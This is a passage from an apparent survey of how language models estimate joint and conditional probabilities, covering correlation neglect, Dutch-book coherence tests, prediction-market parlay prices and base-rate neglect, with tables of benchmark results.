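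The human comparison group consisted of 500 members of the public and 39 superforecasters, people with a strong record in forecasting tournaments. They answered only single questions, because expert time is expensive. Karger and colleagues calculated human forecasts for the pairs by multiplying the median human forecasts for the two questions, as if every pair were independent. This is the error that a test for correlation neglect is meant to detect, and they say it puts the humans at a disadvantage.

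The table gives Brier scores from the July 2024 round. The two models received the crowd's current forecast on market questions and instructions to reason step by step. The second column covers the single questions and every pair for which people had forecast both questions.

| Forecaster | Single questions | Single questions and pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters (pairs multiplied) | 0.096 | 0.076 |
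| General public (pairs multiplied) | 0.121 | 0.096 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.122 | 0.131 |
| GPT-4o | 0.137 | 0.130 |

Adding the pairs widened the gap between superforecasters and the best model from 0.026 to 0.054. Karger and colleagues conclude that models are significantly worse at combination questions.

The scores do not show that the models multiplied, and they suggest that the models made many mistakes of another kind. Exactly one of the four outcomes in a pair happens, so three of the four correct answers are "no", which makes a low Brier score easier to get. A forecaster who knows nothing scores 0.25 by answering 0.5 on a single question, but 0.19 by giving 0.25 to each outcome in a pair. The human scores therefore improved when pairs were included, even though the joint human forecasts were just the products of the forecasts for the two questions. If a model had multiplied its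 own forecasts, its score would normally have improved too.

On dataset questions, the models scored worse on pairs than on single questions. The pair scores here are rough estimates calculated from the published averages and the number of forecasts behind them. The superforecasters' multiplied forecasts scored about 0.08 on pairs, against 0.118 on single questions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet went from 0.138 on single questions to about 0.16 on pairs, and GPT-4o went from 0.161 to about 0.18, which is hardly better than answering 0.25 every time. Both models would probably have done better if they had multiplied the two probabilities.

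Why they did so badly is unclear. They may have given four probabilities that did not add up to 1, mixed up which event happened and which did not, or made careless mistakes across the 32 answers. They may also have overestimated the dependence between events, since two random questions from the same source (on protests in two distant countries, for instance) are often close to independent. Multiplying is roughly correct for such pairs, so a model that always multiplied would lose little accuracy on them.

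A more direct check would compare a model's probability for "both" with the product of its two single forecasts, and look separately at clearly related pairs, such as the weather stations. The 2024 paper gives only scores, but anyone could run this check because Karger and colleagues publish all the forecasts, including those for each half of every pair as a single question.

Newer results are unlikely to settle the matter, because the benchmark seems to have dropped its combination questions. *How well can large language models predict the future?*, an account of the updated benchmark in autumn 2025 by Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, describes rounds of 250 market questions and 250 dataset questions with no pairs, and gives no reason for the change. Murphy (2026), in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, also describes only market and dataset questions in the October and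 November 2025 rounds. Models have improved substantially on single questions since 2024, by about 0.016 Brier points a year according to Bastani and colleagues, so current models would probably do better on pairs too. But nobody has measured on this benchmark how much better they would do, or whether they would allow for dependence.

Karger and colleagues assume in their own significance tests that the questions are independent. They acknowledge that this could make them too confident that one model is better than another, though the variety of their sources reassures them somewhat.

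### Joint probabilities in a table

A second group of tests gives the model the whole joint distribution, so it needs no knowledge of the world. In *Reasoning Under Uncertainty*, Pournemat, Rezaei and colleagues (2025) described variables named X, Y and Z, each with a few possible values labelled by letters, and listed how often every combination had occurred. They asked models for the most common combination, or for the most common value of one variable given the value of another. They also asked models to estimate the probabilities and to generate new samples.

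The table shows accuracy on the "most common" questions for the smallest and largest lists, over 100 prompts each.

| Model | Joint, 12 combinations | Joint, 54 combinations | Conditional, 12 combinations | Conditional, 54 combinations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.59 | 0.21 | 0.83 | 0.62 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.93 | 0.65 | 0.69 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.99 | 0.80 | 0.99 | 0.88 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1.00 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.95 |
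| GPT-4.1 mini | 1.00 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The larger models were almost perfect, and the small ones got much worse as the list grew. Pournemat and colleagues report that joint questions were generally easier than conditional ones. The gap was clearest when the models estimated probabilities, and their joint estimates were almost exactly right. The table is less consistent, partly because a conditional question has far fewer possible answers, which helps a model that is guessing.

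None of this tests whether models multiply the probabilities of related events. In the strike and shipment example, a model that sees "strike and late: 45 months out of 100" only has to copy the number to give the joint probability. To treat the events as independent, it would have to add up the rows and columns to get 0.6 and 0.5 and then multiply them, which takes more work than answering correctly. For P(late | strike), it has to add 45 and 15 and divide 45 by the result, so mistakes there come from choosing the wrong numbers or getting the arithmetic wrong. Word problems based on Bayesian networks (diagrams of which events influence which) are more demanding because they give conditional probabilities that the model must combine itself.

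The study did find errors that would also harm a forecast of related events. Accuracy changed when Pournemat and colleagues reassigned the same frequencies among the same letter labels, so the models were not treating the letters as arbitrary names. When the prompt listed raw observations that the model had to count, performance fell by over 60% as the list grew longer.

A language model can also build a joint distribution one variable at a time. *JoLT* (Shysheya, Bronskill and colleagues, 2025) uses this method to predict several columns of a table together, such as a wine's alcohol content and quality rating. The model adds its prediction for the first column to the text before predicting the second, so the second probability is conditional on the first prediction. Multiplying the two probabilities follows the product rule and does not assume the columns are independent. However, the result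 depends on the order of the columns. In probability theory, P(A) × P(B|A) always equals P(B) × P(A|B), but a language model's estimates of the two products may differ.

### Do models know which things go together?

Real forecasting questions don't come with a table of probabilities. To avoid multiplying 0.6 for the strike by 0.5 for the late shipment, a model needs a rough estimate of how much a strike raises the chance of a late shipment. If that estimate is far off, its joint forecast will be wrong even if it uses the right formula.

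*Epidemiology of Large Language Models*, by Plečko, Okanović and colleagues, tests this kind of knowledge with questions based on ten large datasets about the United States population, covering topics including income, health, drug use, education, occupations and crime. The questions ask, for example, what sex a person with a computer science degree is, or whether a person aged 16 has ever used marijuana. The paper compares the distribution of each model's answers with the real one. The models ranged from small open ones to GPT-4o. The best scored 83 points below the optimal score, and the worst 98 points below.

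Joint frequencies are likely to be hard to learn. Ten yes-or-no characteristics have 1,024 possible combinations, most of which rarely come up in text. Plečko and colleagues cite a classical result in statistics that the data needed to learn a distribution grow exponentially with the number of variables.

The low scores may overstate the models' ignorance, however, because each question is about one person and doesn't call for a percentage. A model may know roughly what share of computer science graduates are men and still answer "male" nearly every time, just as a model that gives a strike a 60% chance may always answer "yes". The benchmark shows that models' answers don't reproduce real frequencies, but it is weaker evidence that the models don't know those frequencies. It also doesn't show that they assume independence. A model that treated sex and field of study as unrelated would give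 the same answer for every degree and score badly, but a model that exaggerated the relationship by relying on a stereotype would score badly too.

### How a market prices combined bets

Prediction markets offer a useful comparison because the price of a combined bet can be checked against the product of the prices of its parts. On Kalshi, an American exchange, traders buy contracts that pay $1 if an event happens, so a price of 60 cents implies a probability of roughly 0.6. A parlay pays only if several events, called legs, all happen. If the legs are independent, its fair price is the product of the leg prices.

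Moshrefi (2026), in *Prices, Probabilities, and Parlays*, compared the two for sports bets from April 29 to May 13, 2026. Single-game prices matched the results well between 30 and 240 minutes before the end of trading, so she kept only parlays whose legs were all in that window. She also excluded parlays with multiple legs on the same game, because those legs are often related. This left 12,639 trades with two to eleven legs.

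The median parlay with two, three or four legs cost almost exactly the product of its leg prices, with price-to-product ratios of 0.991, 0.995 and 0.999. The ratio rose to 1.01 for five legs, 1.07 for eight, 1.22 for ten and 1.31 for eleven, though there were few of the longest parlays. Among parlays of all lengths, those priced at 30 cents won about 24% of the time, and those priced at 40 cents won about 30% of the time.

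Prices above the product are not good evidence here that traders allow for dependence. Dependence can raise the correct probability above the product, as in the five-permit example, where it is 3.8 times the product. But the legs here were different games with little connection, and the parlays won less often than their prices implied. Moshrefi attributes the difference to a markup on parlays. The data can't show whether the markup is a fee, a reserve against misjudging the joint probability, or the result of traders overpaying for a chance of a large win.

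The markup does not fully explain the win rates, since a typical parlay with up to five legs cost at most 1% more than the product. Many of the 12,639 parlays may have shared legs and won or lost together, because fifteen days contain a limited number of games. A few surprising results could then lower the win rate across thousands of trades, so the sample would be much less informative than its size suggests.

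The Kalshi figures are a reason for caution when comparing a model's joint forecast with the product of its single forecasts. A joint forecast equal to the product is correct if the events are independent, and a higher one can arise for reasons unrelated to dependence. Moshrefi's analysis excludes the bets that resemble the five permits, which are same-game parlays such as a team winning and its best player scoring heavily.

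## Checking whether a model's forecasts fit together

A tester can check whether a model's probabilities agree with each other even when the forecasting questions won't have answers for years. The usual method goes back to the mathematician Bruno de Finetti, who in 1937 treated probabilities as betting prices.

### Probabilities as prices

The test treats a probability of 0.4 as a price of 40 cents for a contract like those on Kalshi, and the forecaster has to buy or sell at that price. By de Finetti's theorem, a set of probabilities is coherent exactly when nobody can build a Dutch book against it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* credits Lehman and Kemeny with independently proving in 1955 that coherent probabilities never allow a Dutch book.

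Checking whether a Dutch book can be made against a model's forecasts doesn't require knowing the outcomes, because a Dutch book makes money whatever happens. The test needs only the stated probabilities and the logical relations between the events. Andrews (2026) points out in *Revealed Rationality* that the test is also complete, meaning that if a model's answers pass it, those answers will also pass any other coherence test.

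An example comes from Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, who asked models about the next day's return on a stock, measured in standard deviations of its recent returns. One set of answers included these three:

- The return is between −1 and 0: 0.4000
- The return is between 0 and 1: 0.3833
- The return is between −1 and 1: 0.8167

The two narrow ranges make up the wide one, so the third number should be 0.7833. An arbitrageur, someone who profits from inconsistent prices, can buy a third of a contract on each narrow range and sell a third of a contract on the wide one. The purchases cost $0.2611 and the sale brings in $0.2722, for a gain of $0.0111. If the return lands in either narrow range, one purchase pays a third of a dollar, which covers what the arbitrageur owes on the sale. If it lands anywhere else, no contract pays, so the arbitrageur keeps the gain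 in every case.

That profit also measures how far the probabilities are from fitting together. Raising the two smaller ones by 0.0111 each and lowering the largest by 0.0111 makes them add up, and no smaller set of corrections would.

With more events, a computer can search for the best Dutch book. Let p_i be the stated probability of event i and b_i the stake on it, negative for a sale. Let M_ij be 1 if event i happens in outcome j, and 0 if it does not. The largest guaranteed profit is

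maximum over stakes b of [ minimum over outcomes j of Σ b_i × (M_ij − p_i) ], with Σ |b_i| ≤ 1

The limit on total stakes stops the arbitrageur from increasing the profit indefinitely by betting more. Finding the largest profit under this limit is a linear program, which computers solve quickly when the list of outcomes is short. But 30 unrelated yes-or-no events have over a billion possible outcomes. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (Dragonevskiy, 2026) notes that checking coherence in general is NP-complete, which means no known method stays fast as the number of events grows. Testers therefore work with small sets of events.

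The arbitrageur's profit is useful here only as a measure of how inconsistent the forecasts are. Nobody bets against these models, and a forecaster can avoid the loss by refusing to bet. An arbitrageur who placed every bet the wrong way round would give the forecaster a sure gain.

### Ten checks from 2024

In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (December 2024), Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues applied the idea to questions about real events. They collected questions from the forecasting websites Metaculus and Manifold and generated others from news articles. GPT-4o combined these into related questions, such as whether both the United States and Canada would pass certain AI policies before 2028. When a check needed two different events, they had a model rate how relevant the events were to each other and kept the highest-rated combinations.

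Each forecaster answered every question separately, and the answers had to satisfy ten conditions. The table shows how often o1-mini, then one of OpenAI's newest reasoning models, broke each one. It also shows the correlation between the size of the violations and the Brier score across all forecasters. A correlation near 1 means less consistent forecasters were also less accurate.

| Check | Condition | o1-mini violations (websites / news) | Correlation with Brier score (websites / news) |
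|---|---|---|---|
| NEGATION | P(A) + P(not A) = 1 | 58% / 52% | 0.60 / −0.36 |
| PARAPHRASE | P(A) = P(B) if A and B mean the same | 56% / 53% | 0.57 / 0.13 |
| CONSEQUENCE | P(A) ≤ P(B) if A implies B | 27% / 18% | 0.51 / 0.21 |
| ANDOR | P(A) + P(B) = P(A or B) + P(A and B) | 65% / 57% | 0.20 / 0.02 |
| AND | max(P(A) + P(B) − 1, 0) ≤ P(A and B) ≤ min(P(A), P(B)) | 24% / 23% | 0.68 / 0.54 |
| OR | max(P(A), P(B)) ≤ P(A or B) ≤ min(1, P(A) + P(B)) | 48% / 48% | 0.14 / −0.24 |
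| BUT | P(A or B) = P(A) + P(not A and B) | 60% / 63% | 0.20 / 0.63 |
| COND | P(A) × P(B\|A) = P(A and B) | 41% / 66% | 0.92 / 0.71 |
| CONDCOND | P(A) × P(B\|A) × P(C\|A and B) = P(A, B and C) | 30% / 54% | 0.78 / 0.75 |
| EXPEVIDENCE | P(A) = P(A\|B) × P(B) + P(A\|not B) × (1 − P(B)) | 47% / 45% | 0.20 / −0.11 |

Paleka and colleagues did not count tiny discrepancies. They measured the profit an arbitrageur could guarantee against a market maker whose prices move as people trade, and counted a violation when it reached 0.01. That is about the size of the error in giving two rival parties a combined 110% chance of winning. For COND, with q standing for P(A) × P(B|A) and r for P(A and B), the profit is

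−2 × ln( √(q × r) + √((1 − q) × (1 − r)) )

If q equals r, the expression in brackets is 1 and the profit is zero. In the strike and shipment example, the model gives a probability of 0.6 for a strike, 0.75 for a late shipment given a strike, and 0.30 for both, so q = 0.45 and r = 0.30. The profit is 0.024, more than twice the threshold.

The AND check detects the conjunction fallacy and joint probabilities that are too low. On both sets of questions, o1-mini violated it less often than most other rules. But AND is one of the easiest rules to satisfy. In the strike example it allows any value from 0.10 to 0.50, whereas COND allows only one. The 24% violation rate for AND is therefore not good evidence that o1-mini handled joint probabilities better than conditional ones.

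The 0.92 correlation for COND on the website questions is striking, but it comes from at most 15 forecasters, several of which were the same model with and without step-by-step reasoning. Models that are better at one task also tend to be better at others, which could explain part of the correlation. Error rates on MMLU, a general knowledge test, had a correlation of 0.55 with Brier scores on the website questions and 0.38 on the news questions. The correlation for COND was higher than that for MMLU on both sets. The correlation for NEGATION was lower on the news questions, where forecasters that were more consistent on that check were slightly less accurate.

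Paleka and colleagues point out that a forecaster who answers 0.5 to everything passes NEGATION, PARAPHRASE and EXPEVIDENCE. This forecaster passes seven of the ten checks and fails only BUT, COND and CONDCOND. It fails COND, for example, because 0.5 × 0.5 is 0.25, not 0.5. The three checks it fails had the highest correlations with accuracy on the news questions, which makes sense if the other checks are easier to pass without knowing anything. On the website questions, however, BUT had a correlation of only 0.20.

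Paleka and colleagues then tried to make the forecasts consistent. Their ArbitrageForecaster takes a question, generates logically related ones, and asks a base model for the probability of each. It then replaces the answers with the consistent set that an arbitrageur would use to make the largest guaranteed profit. If the model answers 0.7 and 0.4 to two wordings of the same question, both become 0.555, whose log-odds are the average of theirs. The procedure can also run on its own output, up to four times in their tests.

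With GPT-4o mini as the base model, this made forecasts more consistent on the checks it used, especially NEGATION, but did not reliably improve consistency on the other checks or the Brier score. This is not surprising, because making P(A) and P(not A) add up to 1 adds no information about the world and does not make P(A and B) consistent with P(B|A). Paleka and colleagues warn that a model trained on consistency alone could learn to score well on consistency without forecasting any better.

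### Checking every rule at once

Ten separate checks can miss inconsistencies that appear only when many answers are combined. Andrews and Sarkar avoid this by running the linear program on a whole set of events. They chose 100 stock-date pairs between August and December 2025. For each pair, they gave the model the previous 60 daily returns and divided the next day's return into four ranges: below −1, −1 to 0, 0 to 1, and above 1. These ranges form 14 events, excluding the impossible event and the certain one. They asked the model about each event in a separate session, so it could not see its other answers.

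The study covered 15 models and 365,100 requests, about 345,500 of them to GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI. Andrews and Sarkar chose it as their main model partly because early trials suggested it was unusually coherent. The guaranteed profit available from its forecasts averaged 0.002067 per dollar staked. It was at least 0.001 in 48 of the 100 cases and at least 0.01 in 6. Rounding can't explain this, because the model gave four decimal places, which limits the profit from rounding to 0.00005.

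Other models were far less coherent. Mistral Small 3.2 had the highest average profit, 0.1994, nearly a hundred times higher. The profit equals the smallest correction that would make the answers coherent, so a typical set of answers from that model contained at least one probability that had to move by about 0.20. The models differed much less in accuracy, with Brier scores from 0.1966 to 0.2157, but the more coherent models tended to be more accurate (rank correlation 0.91). Of the 105 pairs of models, 101 differed significantly in profit, but only 32 did in Brier score.

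Several models have training data that runs past the dates in the sample, so they may have seen some of the outcomes. This could affect their Brier scores, but it doesn't undermine the coherence test, because a model that had memorized the outcomes would pass it perfectly.

The same test works for outcomes that nobody knows yet. Andrews and Sarkar asked GPT-OSS-120B about a single trading day 2, 5 or 10 years ahead and found average profits of 0.0070 to 0.0080, more than three times the next-day average.

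### Joint events

The model's forecasts fit together less well when they included joint events. For each of 50 dates, Andrews and Sarkar showed the model two stocks and asked for the 14 probabilities for each, plus the probabilities of all 16 combinations of ranges. Including the combinations raised the average profit by 0.00244, more than the model's entire profit in the basic test.

Some increase is expected, because adding events to a set can never lower the largest Dutch book. Another comparison used sets of the same size to separate the effect of more events from the effect of closer relations between them. Each set had the four probabilities for one stock and four joint probabilities. In a "linked" set, the four joint probabilities had to add up to one of the single ones, such as the chance that stock A falls in the lowest range, while in a "dispersed" set they did not. Linked sets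 had higher average profits, by 0.00097 for two stocks and by 0.0021 for the same stock on two days. These differences are small in absolute terms but large for a model whose basic profit was 0.002.

### The effect of wording

Andrews and Sarkar tested how the request affects the coherence of GPT-OSS-120B's forecasts. In one experiment, they added an irrelevant remark from the person asking. Most of the seven remarks significantly increased incoherence, including "I had coffee this morning, by the way" and a comment that the person's phone battery was at 70%. The largest increases came from remarks that the person felt optimistic or that their gut feeling was a probability of about 70%. Such remarks raised the profit as much as tenfold.

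The same remark about a gut feeling accompanied all 14 questions, including questions about an event and its opposite. If a model moves toward 70% on both, the two probabilities can add up to more than 1.

Useful information didn't always make the model more coherent. Telling it how often returns had fallen in each range over the past 60 days did, but telling it to count the returns itself and then adjust the proportions made it much less coherent. Adding the company's name raised incoherence a little, and adding a news headline raised it more. The headline may still have improved the forecasts, since the model could have reacted sensibly to the news but by different amounts in different sessions.

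GPT-OSS-120B gave the same answer on all five attempts for 95% of questions, so random variation was not the main cause, and averaging the attempts helped only modestly.

Grouping the questions made the biggest difference. Asking about an event and its opposite together reduced incoherence, but pairing more loosely related events increased it. Asking about all 14 events in one request nearly eliminated it, leaving about as much as rounding would produce. In that case, the model needs to estimate only four probabilities, one for each range, and can add them to get the rest. This suggests that much of the incoherence comes from estimating related events separately rather than from an inability to apply the rules.

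Asking about everything at once does not necessarily make the forecasts more accurate, and users who want one forecast are unlikely to ask for thirteen others. Andrews and Sarkar also note that their evidence comes from one subject, stock returns, and that they tested these variations on only one model. Dragonevskiy's results with much smaller models, of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, are similar in one respect. Their answers were close to coherent within one question format, but bets across formats and negations could guarantee a profit of up to $0.15 per dollar staked.

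### Why correlation neglect can pass

A coherent forecaster can be badly wrong. Andrews and Sarkar give the example of someone who is certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150%. Dragonevskiy found that the largest model tested was sometimes nearly coherent only because it was almost certain of most of its answers. Correlation neglect matters especially here, because a forecaster who multiplies the probabilities of related events as if they were independent can pass every test of coherence.

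The proof applies to events that are logically unrelated, meaning that every combination of them is possible. Gilio and Sanfilippo (2020), in *Compound conditionals, Fréchet-Hoeffding bounds, and Frank t-norms*, call such events "logically independent". A strike and a late shipment are logically unrelated because either can happen with or without the other, but they are not statistically independent.

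Let x be the model's probability for A and y its probability for B, and suppose that it answers xy for both. The answer is never too high for the AND check, because multiplying x by a number no greater than 1 can't increase it, and the same is true of y. It is never too low, because xy can't be negative and

xy − (x + y − 1) = (1 − x) × (1 − y) ≥ 0

If a model gives A probability x and B probability y and multiplies them to get P(A and B), its answer xy always lies within the permitted limits. *Conditional Random Quantities and Compounds of Conditionals* (2013) states that for two logically unrelated events, any joint probability within these limits is coherent. If the model also treats the events as independent when asked for P(B|A), it answers y. The COND check compares P(A and B) with P(A)P(B|A), and the model passes because both equal xy. With a third event of probability z, both sides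 of the CONDCOND check equal xyz.

The same argument covers any number of events and any combination of bets. Each possible combination of outcomes gets the product of the probabilities of its parts. If a strike has probability 0.6 and a late shipment 0.5, the products are 0.30 for both, 0.30 for a strike alone, 0.20 for a late shipment alone and 0.20 for neither. These products are never negative and always add up to 1, so they form a probability distribution. All the answers of a model that multiplies come from this distribution, so by de Finetti's theorem there is no Dutch book against them. Gilio and Sanfilippo prove a more general version that allows conditional events.

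A simple rule for joint probabilities can pass the AND check for every pair of events and still give incoherent forecasts. Suppose a model always gives the lowest joint probability that the check allows. For three events with a probability of 0.5 each, it would give 0 to every pair, which means that no two of them can happen together. The three probabilities then can't total more than 1, but they total 1.5. Gilio and Sanfilippo show that the lowest permitted values can be incoherent for three events, while products of the individual probabilities are always coherent.

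In the two-stock experiment, multiplying the stocks' probabilities would usually be a mistake, because stocks often rise and fall together. But if a model's probabilities for each stock were coherent, multiplying them to get the 16 combinations would add no incoherence. The extra profit of 0.00244 therefore comes from some other inconsistency. The model may, for example, have started from slightly different single-stock probabilities in each session. The test can't show whether the model allowed for the correlation between the stocks.

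Improving a model's coherence, whether by repairing its answers or by using coherence as a training reward, need not reduce correlation neglect. A model can easily get a perfect coherence score by multiplying the probabilities of individual events as if they were independent.

Multiplying probabilities can be incoherent when events are logically related. The two candidates for the same seat can't both win, so a model that gives each a 0.4 chance and multiplies to get a 0.16 chance of both winning is incoherent. The AND check would miss this, because it allows anything from 0 to 0.4. The linear program would catch it, because none of the outcomes it lists has both candidates winning.

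### Questions that would reveal it

A coherence test can reveal correlation neglect if a model's conditional probabilities reflect the relationship between two events but its joint probability does not. Suppose a model gives 0.6 for a strike, 0.75 for a late shipment given a strike, and 0.30 for both. An arbitrageur can make a guaranteed profit by buying a contract on both events for 0.30, selling a conditional contract on the late shipment for 0.75, and selling three quarters of a contract on the strike for 0.45. The conditional contract is cancelled and its price refunded if there is no strike.

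| Outcome | Contract on both | Conditional contract | Contract on the strike | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strike, late | +0.70 | −0.25 | −0.30 | +0.15 |
| Strike, on time | −0.30 | +0.75 | −0.30 | +0.15 |
| No strike | −0.30 | 0 | +0.45 | +0.15 |

The arbitrageur always gains 0.15, the difference between the correct joint probability of 0.45 and the model's 0.30. If the model had answered 0.5 to the conditional question, there would be no such bet.

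Asking about a shared cause can also reveal incoherent forecasts. In the example of the five permits, the government supports the project with probability 0.5, and if it does, each office approves with probability 0.9. Given government support, each office refuses with probability 0.1, so any two offices both approve with probability at least 0.8. A model that accepts these numbers must therefore give two permits a joint probability of at least 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40. If it instead multiplies the permits' overall probabilities of 0.6 to get 0.36, its forecasts are incoherent. For all five permits the minimum is 0.25, far above the 0.08 that multiplying gives.

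Neither method works on a model that treats the events as independent, since it would give the same probability with and without a strike, or with and without government support. Catching that error requires a correct answer from outside the model. A tester can describe a situation in which the dependence is known and calculate the answer, or wait for real events and compare the model's joint forecasts with how often both events happened.

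Comparing joint forecasts with outcomes requires many pairs of events. If a model gives pairs of related events a joint probability of 0.36 and both events happen in 45% of the pairs, it takes about 120 pairs for the gap to reach two standard errors. The pairs also have to be independent of each other, which rules out a set of questions that all depend on one election. The forecasts for the individual events need checking too, because a joint forecast can be too low when the model multiplies correctly but underestimates each event.

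## Conditional probabilities and updating on new evidence

A coherence test can show that a model's joint probability conflicts with its own conditional probability, but a model can pass the test even when its conditional probability is badly wrong. People often need the conditional probability itself. For example, a doctor wants to know how likely a disease is given a test result.

### A positive test result

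*Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) uses the example of breast cancer screening. About 1% of the women screened have cancer. The test is positive for 80% of women with cancer and negative for 90% of women without it. Out of 1,000 women:

- 10 have cancer, and 8 of them test positive.
- 990 do not have cancer, and 99 of them test positive anyway.

So 107 women test positive and 8 of them have cancer, which makes P(cancer|positive) 8/107, or about 7.5%.

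Physicians sometimes answer 80%, mistaking P(positive|cancer) for P(cancer|positive). Base-rate neglect gives a different wrong answer. A positive result is eight times as likely with cancer as without it (80% against 10%), so someone who ignores how rare cancer is would put the odds of cancer at 8 to 1, or 89%. That would be correct if half the women had cancer.

If a model's answers agree with the base rate and the two test rates but put the share of women who test positive at 20%, they violate the law of total probability, which gives 10.7%.

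Someone can also update too little or too much on the evidence. A positive result should multiply the odds of cancer by 8, from 1:99 to 8:99, which is a probability of about 7.5%. A posterior of 3% is therefore too low, and 30% is too high.

A single answer often fits more than one of these errors. For example, 89% could come from ignoring the base rate or from overreacting to the test. A tester has to vary the base rate and the strength of the evidence independently to tell which error occurred. Jhang's slope test, described earlier, varies the base rate.

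### Questions that state the numbers

A model can combine probabilities incorrectly even when the question supplies every number it needs. *DIAG* (2026), a paper on training models in mathematics, describes a question in which machine A makes 60% of a factory's items and machine B makes 40%, with defect rates of 5% and 3%. Asked for the probability that a defective item came from A, the model answered 5/8, using only the defect rates. The correct answer is 5/7, because A also makes more of the items. The model then checked that 5/8 and 3/8 add up to 1, but this check could not detect the error, because any two numbers add up to 1 after each is divided by their sum.

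The error looks small only because the two machines make similar numbers of items. In a follow-up question where A makes 1% of the items, the same shortcut still gives 62.5%, but the correct answer is 1.66%. A test whose base rates are all close to one half will therefore miss most base-rate neglect.

*CogBias* (2026) cites earlier work in which both people and language models neglected base rates less when a question used counts, such as "8 of the 107 women who test positive", instead of percentages. It also cites a 2024 finding by Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi that GPT-4 neglected base rates about as often as people do.

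Newer models update their probabilities much more accurately if they can reason first. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, tested models on invented protein classes so that they couldn't know the answers from training. Each model received a prior over the classes, chose experiments, saw the results and stated its new probabilities, which the researchers compared with the exact posterior. Without reasoning, the models violated Bayes' rule. Modern reasoning models computed the posterior exactly and stayed consistent over more than ten pieces of evidence. When the calculation had no exact solution, models that could run code still came close. Earlier work assumed that models need special training or an outside program to update properly, but these results suggest that many current models need neither when the question is fully specified.

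Other questions state the base rate but leave the model to estimate the strength of the evidence. *Rationality Check!* (2025) includes a question about a study with 995 nurses and 5 doctors. John, a randomly chosen participant, is 34, lives in a nice house in a fancy neighbourhood, is interested in politics and invests a lot of time in his career. The model must say whether he is more likely to be a nurse or a doctor. The odds start at 199 to 1 in favour of nurse, so the description would have to fit doctors 199 times as well as nurses to make the two equally likely. No reasonable estimate is that high, so the answer is "nurse". But the prompt asks the model to "act like a participant in this survey", so a model that answers "doctor" may be imitating a typical person, as the digital twins did on the Linda problem.

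### Questions where the model supplies the numbers

In real forecasts and advice, a model usually has to estimate the base rate and the strength of the evidence itself, but a tester can still compare its answer with those estimates. *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026) uses such a task from a 2019 study by Cao and colleagues, about whether a man or a woman who performed surgery is more likely to be a doctor. The task doesn't include how common male and female doctors are, so each person or model uses its own prior. Cao and colleagues found that people combined their priors and their view of the evidence accurately. The 2026 study gave the same scenario to Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o and collected 420 responses from each.

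Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, compares questions that state the numbers with questions that describe them in words, and uses much newer models. Each question depends on a hidden fact that the model has to infer from records. In one example, several sources report on whether a textile plant will close. Careful sources are right 85% of the time and careless ones 55%. The records imply a probability of 0.258 that one source, a gazette, is careful. The gazette reports that the plant will stay open, so the chance of closure is 0.114 if the gazette is careful and 0.374 if it is careless. The law of total probability then gives

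0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374 = 0.307

Potash asked for the overall probability and each of its components in separate requests, then measured the gap, in log-odds, between the model's direct answer and the probability its components implied. For example, a direct answer of 0.35 and components that imply 0.307 give a gap of about 0.2. In the version with verbal descriptions, the prompt uses phrases such as "most sources are careful", and the model has to choose its own numbers.

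The table shows the average gap for five of the seven models.

| Hidden fact | Numbers | GPT-6.1 Sol | Claude Opus 5.5 | DeepSeek V4-Pro | Gemini 3.8 Flash | Claude Haiku 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which fault a machine has | stated | 0.000 | 0.006 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.002 |
| Which fault a machine has | in words | 0.044 | 0.055 | 0.094 | 0.075 | 0.110 |
| Whether a source is careful | stated | 0.000 | 0.045 | 0.001 | 0.013 | 0.020 |
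| Whether a source is careful | in words | 0.152 | 0.176 | 0.078 | 0.261 | 0.382 |
| Part of a longer claim, or a source's kind | stated | 0.012 | 0.046 | 0.186 | 0.169 | 0.376 |
| Part of a longer claim, or a source's kind | in words | 0.164 | 0.230 | 0.307 | 0.641 | 0.798 |

The models were almost perfectly consistent when a question stated the numbers and had a single hidden fact, although this rests on only five questions of each type. They were less consistent when given verbal descriptions, but the gap stayed small in the fault questions. The gaps were largest for longer claims that are true only if all their parts are true, when several sources reported on different parts.

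Those longer claims are conjunctions, so they are also relevant to the conjunction errors discussed earlier. Claude Haiku 5.5 and DeepSeek V4-Pro tended to give the whole claim a higher probability than their own estimates for its components implied, as a model that overrates conjunctions would. Gemini 3.8 Flash tended to give it a lower probability than its estimates implied, so no fixed correction would work for all the models.

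Potash also asked some questions in three wordings, to distinguish unstable answers from consistently mismatched ones. Z.ai's GLM 5.3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash had the same average gap of 0.26. GLM's gaps mostly changed direction with the wording, so averaging several answers would shrink them. Gemini's gaps varied about as much, but around values other than zero, so averaging would still leave a gap. Longer reasoning didn't predict consistency. GPT-6.1 Sol was the most consistent model and used about 400 tokens of reasoning per answer, while DeepSeek V4-Pro used about 16,900 and came third.

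In every model, answers with larger gaps tended to be further from the truth (rank correlations of 0.40 to 0.62), so a large gap is a useful warning. Part of this correlation is automatic, because two estimates that are far apart can't both be close to the truth. The gap doesn't show which estimate to trust, though. The estimate computed from the model's components was more accurate than its direct estimate in only 39% to 49% of cases.

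In *Partition, Prompt, Aggregate*, Wolf, Kleine Buening and colleagues (2026) applied the law of total probability to models' estimates about groups of people. They repeatedly split a population in half and asked models for an estimate about each subgroup. The average of these estimates, weighted by subgroup size, should equal the models' direct estimate for the whole population. Leading models often broke this rule across several subjects. The averages built from small subgroups were often closer to real human data than the direct estimates, a pattern Wolf and colleagues call the "macro fallacy".

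The difference in tasks probably explains the disagreement. Wolf and colleagues' models could draw on what they had learned about particular kinds of people, and splitting the population called up that knowledge. Potash's models had to infer a hidden fact from a few invented records, so splitting the question mostly added estimates that could be wrong. DeepSeek's largest errors, for instance, were in its probabilities for the hidden fact.

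### Moving too little or too far

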